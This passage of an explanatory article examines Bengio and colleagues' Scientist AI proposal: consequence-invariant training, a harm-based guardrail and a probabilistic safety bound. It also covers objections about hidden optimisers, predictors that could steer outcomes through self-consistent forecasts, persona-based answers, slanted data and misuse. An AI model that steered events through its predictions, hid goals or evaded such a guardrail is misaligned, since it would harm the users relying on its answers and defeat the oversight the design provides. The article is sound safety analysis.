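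The paper also gives a mathematical definition based on symmetry. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the prior given the past, then swapping them everywhere shouldn't change how training treats a predictor. Its main example is essentially a marker on a number line that moves one step up or down at a time. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. It could bring the marker to +5 by forecasting a 75% chance of "up" whenever the marker is below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

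But this world looks the same if we swap up and down, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives "up" a 75% chance at +3 must give "down" a 75% chance at −3. The symmetry excludes the steering rule, which favours "up" at both points. It still allows steering toward 0, because swapping up and down leaves that rule unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this kind of symmetry. A partly trained predictor usually won't, because its errors can be lopsided, so they require only that the training process be symmetric. They acknowledge that the strength of this protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they don't analyse, and that the property is hard to check from a system's answers.

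### The guardrail

An honest answer can still do harm, so the scaffold checks each answer before releasing it. Designers first specify a harmful event $H$. The predictor then estimates how much releasing the answer $q$ would raise the log-odds of $H$, compared with giving no answer:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c,\ do(\text{answer} = q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c,\ do(\text{no answer})\big).$$

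Here $c$ is the context and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A forecast that raises the chance of a bank run from 1% to 2% has a $\Delta$ of 0.70, so the scaffold withholds it. A forecast that raises the chance from 50% to 51% also adds one percentage point, but its $\Delta$ is only 0.04, so the scaffold releases it. Small increases can also accumulate. If fifty answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds, every one would pass, but together they would raise a 1% risk to 60%. The safety argument therefore needs the further assumption that the whole series of answers would be safe if the predictor were perfectly honest.

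The rule also treats silence as the safe option, which is doubtful when a nurse asks whether two drugs are dangerous together. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

The guardrail, like the tie-break by predicted harm, makes the whole system an agent with one narrow, explicit goal, but the predictor inside it can still be an oracle.

### The safety bound

The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Such a predictor might underestimate the harm of exactly those answers that help bring $H$ about, so that the guardrail lets them through. The main theorem says that, at every step of training,

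$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

We sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, as they are before training. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. For example, if at most 1 in 100,000 predictors in any band is dangerous before training, and training can multiply that share by at most 50, then the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 50 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,000.

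The proof takes a few lines. The overall probability of danger is an average over the bands $B$, and within each band the probability is at most $C \times R$:

$$\sum_B P(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\,P(B) \;\le\; C R \sum_B P(B) = C R.$$

The bound is useful only if $C$ and $R$ are small, and nobody can compute either directly. In the example, a $C$ of 100,000 would raise the bound to 1, making it uninformative.

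Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users requires the predictor to misjudge 100 messages for each of them. If 1% of predictors at a given loss make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

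$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the number could be very different. Neural networks tend to make related mistakes on related inputs, so a predictor that has wrongly learned that agreeing with a distressed user is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of predictors in some band had learned this, $R$ would be at least 1%.

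An appendix refines the argument by bounding the share of dangerous predictors within each band by

$$\exp\left(K_t + K_0 + \ln N - d\,\Psi\right).$$

The product $d\,\Psi$ measures how rare dangerous predictors are among those with equal loss. It could be enormous, because $d$ is roughly the number of possible queries. $N$ is the number of different patterns of error that would cause the harm, and $K_0$ and $K_t$ measure how much the random starting weights and the training favour those patterns. Bengio and colleagues concede that $\Psi$ can become very small if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot with little change in loss. A shared misconception about distressed users might be such an error.

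Bengio and colleagues expect $C$ to be small because consequence-invariant training never measures danger. Training is generally very good at finding rare things, since accurate predictors are rare among random networks, but that ability doesn't favor one predictor over another with equal loss. Training could still favor dangerous predictors through accidental correlation, for instance if they happened to be easier to reach. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether gradients and other quantities visible to training can identify dangerous predictors within a band, and searching bands for such predictors directly. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, though finding none wouldn't confirm it.

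| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows from $C$ and $R$ | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Argued from the lack of a direct signal |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments and proposed tests |
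| Training converges to the posterior | Assumed |
| Honest answers behind the guardrail are safe as a series | Assumed, or checked for each use |

A simpler result doesn't depend on $C$ being small. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the predictor eventually becomes safe too. But this doesn't show that the predictor is safe before it converges, and real training always stops before then.

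LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim goes further than the theorem, which doesn't establish how accurate a real predictor would be. The guardrail also makes the system safer partly by withholding answers that may be accurate and useful.

### Goals and knowledge inside the network

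A network might develop goals even if no training signal rewards them. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* makes this objection, arguing that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, one that picks its outputs for their results, because consequentialists are more general than collections of heuristics. A commenter replies that developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, rather than trapping a finished agent in a box and telling it to make its predictions match reality.

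Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. An optimiser hidden in the network would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to cause serious harm, so the bound already covers it. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which becomes a reason to think $R$ could be large. A single hidden optimiser could produce thousands of coordinated errors. If many highly accurate predictors contained one with harmful aims, $R$ would be large even in the low-loss bands that training is meant to reach. The loss might not reveal the optimiser either, because errors on a few thousand queries out of billions would barely change the average.

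The posterior could also give significant weight to the possibility that a hostile agent produced some of the data. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor that accurately models such an agent would also predict the harm the agent does, which would make the guardrail more likely to withhold answers.

Current language models may also represent the truth internally but output what some persona would say, as Robert Wiblin explains in his summary of an interview with Bengio. Scientist AI is supposed to let people ask what the model represents as true. But a predictor could learn to treat "this bridge is safe" as meaning "an engineer would call this bridge safe". The two statements are both true or both false in nearly all the data. They differ only where engineers are wrong, which is where an independent answer would be most valuable.

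Bengio and colleagues reply that the meaning given to a statement has to fit with its paraphrases, its translations, the measurements and any statements that contradict it, so a mistaken meaning should cause errors somewhere. The Explainer also has to put its reasons into words. They concede that knowledge with no verbal form could escape both checks, and say the problem is only partly mitigated. One test they propose compares answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask for a fact or for what somebody would claim.

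### Experiments, data and misuse

A predictor that learns only from a fixed dataset may fall behind systems that run their own experiments, as Gwern argued about tool AI. Bengio and colleagues would have people or the scaffold run searches and experiments and give the predictor the results as context. Any trained component that chooses what to look up should be rewarded only for improving the predictor's fit to the posterior. This component would still be an agent, with knowledge as its goal. Yudkowsky's worry that a question-answering system might seize matter to build computers would apply more to this component than to the predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of agents with tools to future work.

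Consequence-invariant training also can't correct a slanted dataset. Suppose a chemical company supplies river measurements only from days when the water was clean. Every record is true, but an honest predictor might still conclude that the river is safe, much as the prosecutor's truthful reports served his purpose. Contextualization helps less with selective measurements than with false claims, where a planted post counts only as evidence that somebody wrote it. The predictor also models how records came to be in the dataset, so it could notice the selection, but only if other evidence revealed it. Bengio and colleagues exclude such attacks from their argument by assuming that nobody has curated the data to produce a particular effect.

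The guardrail depends on the same data, so if those data contain no evidence that a new chemical is poisonous, the posterior will underestimate the harm of recommending it. People could then be hurt even if the theorem holds, because the theorem measures danger by the harm the posterior predicts.

The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on top of the predictor, such as a loop that uses an honest predictor to pursue a bad goal. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions and banning questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out these questions and any whose answers would probably cause significant harm. Read strictly, the ban would also exclude the petrol forecast and the baker's question about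 her shop, since both depend on how people behave.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system and suggests supplementing its assessments with partly independent controls. For example, if an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor could forecast the patch's effects and a separate check could test the patch itself. The separate check seems particularly important because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a single error could affect both the answer and the decision to release it.

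### What LawZero has built

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. *Safety from Honesty* reports no experiments, and Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and that tests of each component would come in stages. In late 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as one that researchers were building. No accuracy figures or safety tests for a trained Scientist AI predictor had been found by then, although some may exist.

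When LawZero launched, Bengio said he wanted to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. His reason, quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, was that a guardrail should be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. In September 2026, Canada and Germany gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the money will help pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure.

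Bengio and colleagues suggest a test that takes less compute than training a large predictor from scratch and could be done first. An existing language model would be trained further on contextualized data with their objective, and its safety and reasoning compared with those of ordinary models. Good results would support the method, but they wouldn't show that the model has no stake in its answers, because it would first have been trained to imitate people who had a stake in theirs.
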